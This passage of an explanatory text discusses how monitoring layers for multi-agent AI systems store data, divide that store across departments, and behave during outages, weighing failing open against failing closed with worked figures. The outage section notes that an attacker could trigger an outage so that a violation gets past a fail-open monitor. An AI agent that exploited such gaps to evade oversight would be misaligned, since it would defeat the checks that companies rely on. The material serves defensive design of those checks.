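A monitor that tracks data for every agent accumulates a lot of it. FORGE's graph contains messages and tool results, and the central version of Wu and Gong's system holds every department's records. An attacker who broke into either could learn more than by hijacking any single agent.

A store can reduce this risk by keeping only labels and identifiers, not the protected text. A thief would then learn that a confidential project called Titan exists, but not what is in its files. However, the system could no longer compare drafts with the protected text, so it would depend more on labels staying attached to the data.

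The other remedy is to divide the store, as Distributed Sentinel does. An intruder who broke into marketing's sidecar would see marketing's records and any tokens the sidecar had received, but could ask other departments only yes-or-no questions. But no single holder has all the facts needed for a rule about combinations, such as the one the Lisbon email breaks. A company could keep most records with their owners and centralise only the few categories that such rules need.

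### When the layer stops working

If the layer is down, the company can block every action that needs a check (failing closed) or let them all through (failing open). Let *u* be the share of actions attempted during outages and π the share of actions that are violations. Failing open lets through violations amounting to a fraction *u*π of all actions, while failing closed blocks legitimate actions amounting to *u*(1 − π). If *u* and π are both 1%, then out of every 10,000 actions, failing open lets through one violation and failing closed blocks 99 legitimate actions. These figures assume that outages happen at random, so they understate the risk of failing open if an attacker can cause an outage and attempt a violation during it.

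MAS-Guard's system layer fails open when a check times out, while FORGE's approval rule fails closed. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) recommends failing closed when a request for human approval times out. OpenAI now similarly expects its own staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

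Dividing the layer makes an outage smaller but can make outages more frequent. If an email has tokens from *n* departments, and each department's sidecar is unavailable independently for a share *u* of the time, the chance that at least one can't answer is

1 − (1 − u)ⁿ.

With five departments and *u* at 1%, this is 4.9%. A single central monitor with the same reliability would be unavailable only 1% of the time, but each outage would affect every agent at once. Tran and colleagues' design avoids part of the problem because the control plane sends policies in advance, so the sidecars could continue with the last version they received.

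The choice can also differ by action. During an outage, a local guard could let agents read and draft but hold anything that would leave the company. A simple rule to hold all mail to customers would be enough to stop the Titan email, and the guard wouldn't need any information about why the codename was secret.

A local guard also helps when the shared layer is running but makes a mistake. In tests of MAS-Guard, its two layers together let fewer attacks through than either layer alone. A second guard adds less if it uses the same policy file and labels, because an error in the file or the labels would affect both guards.
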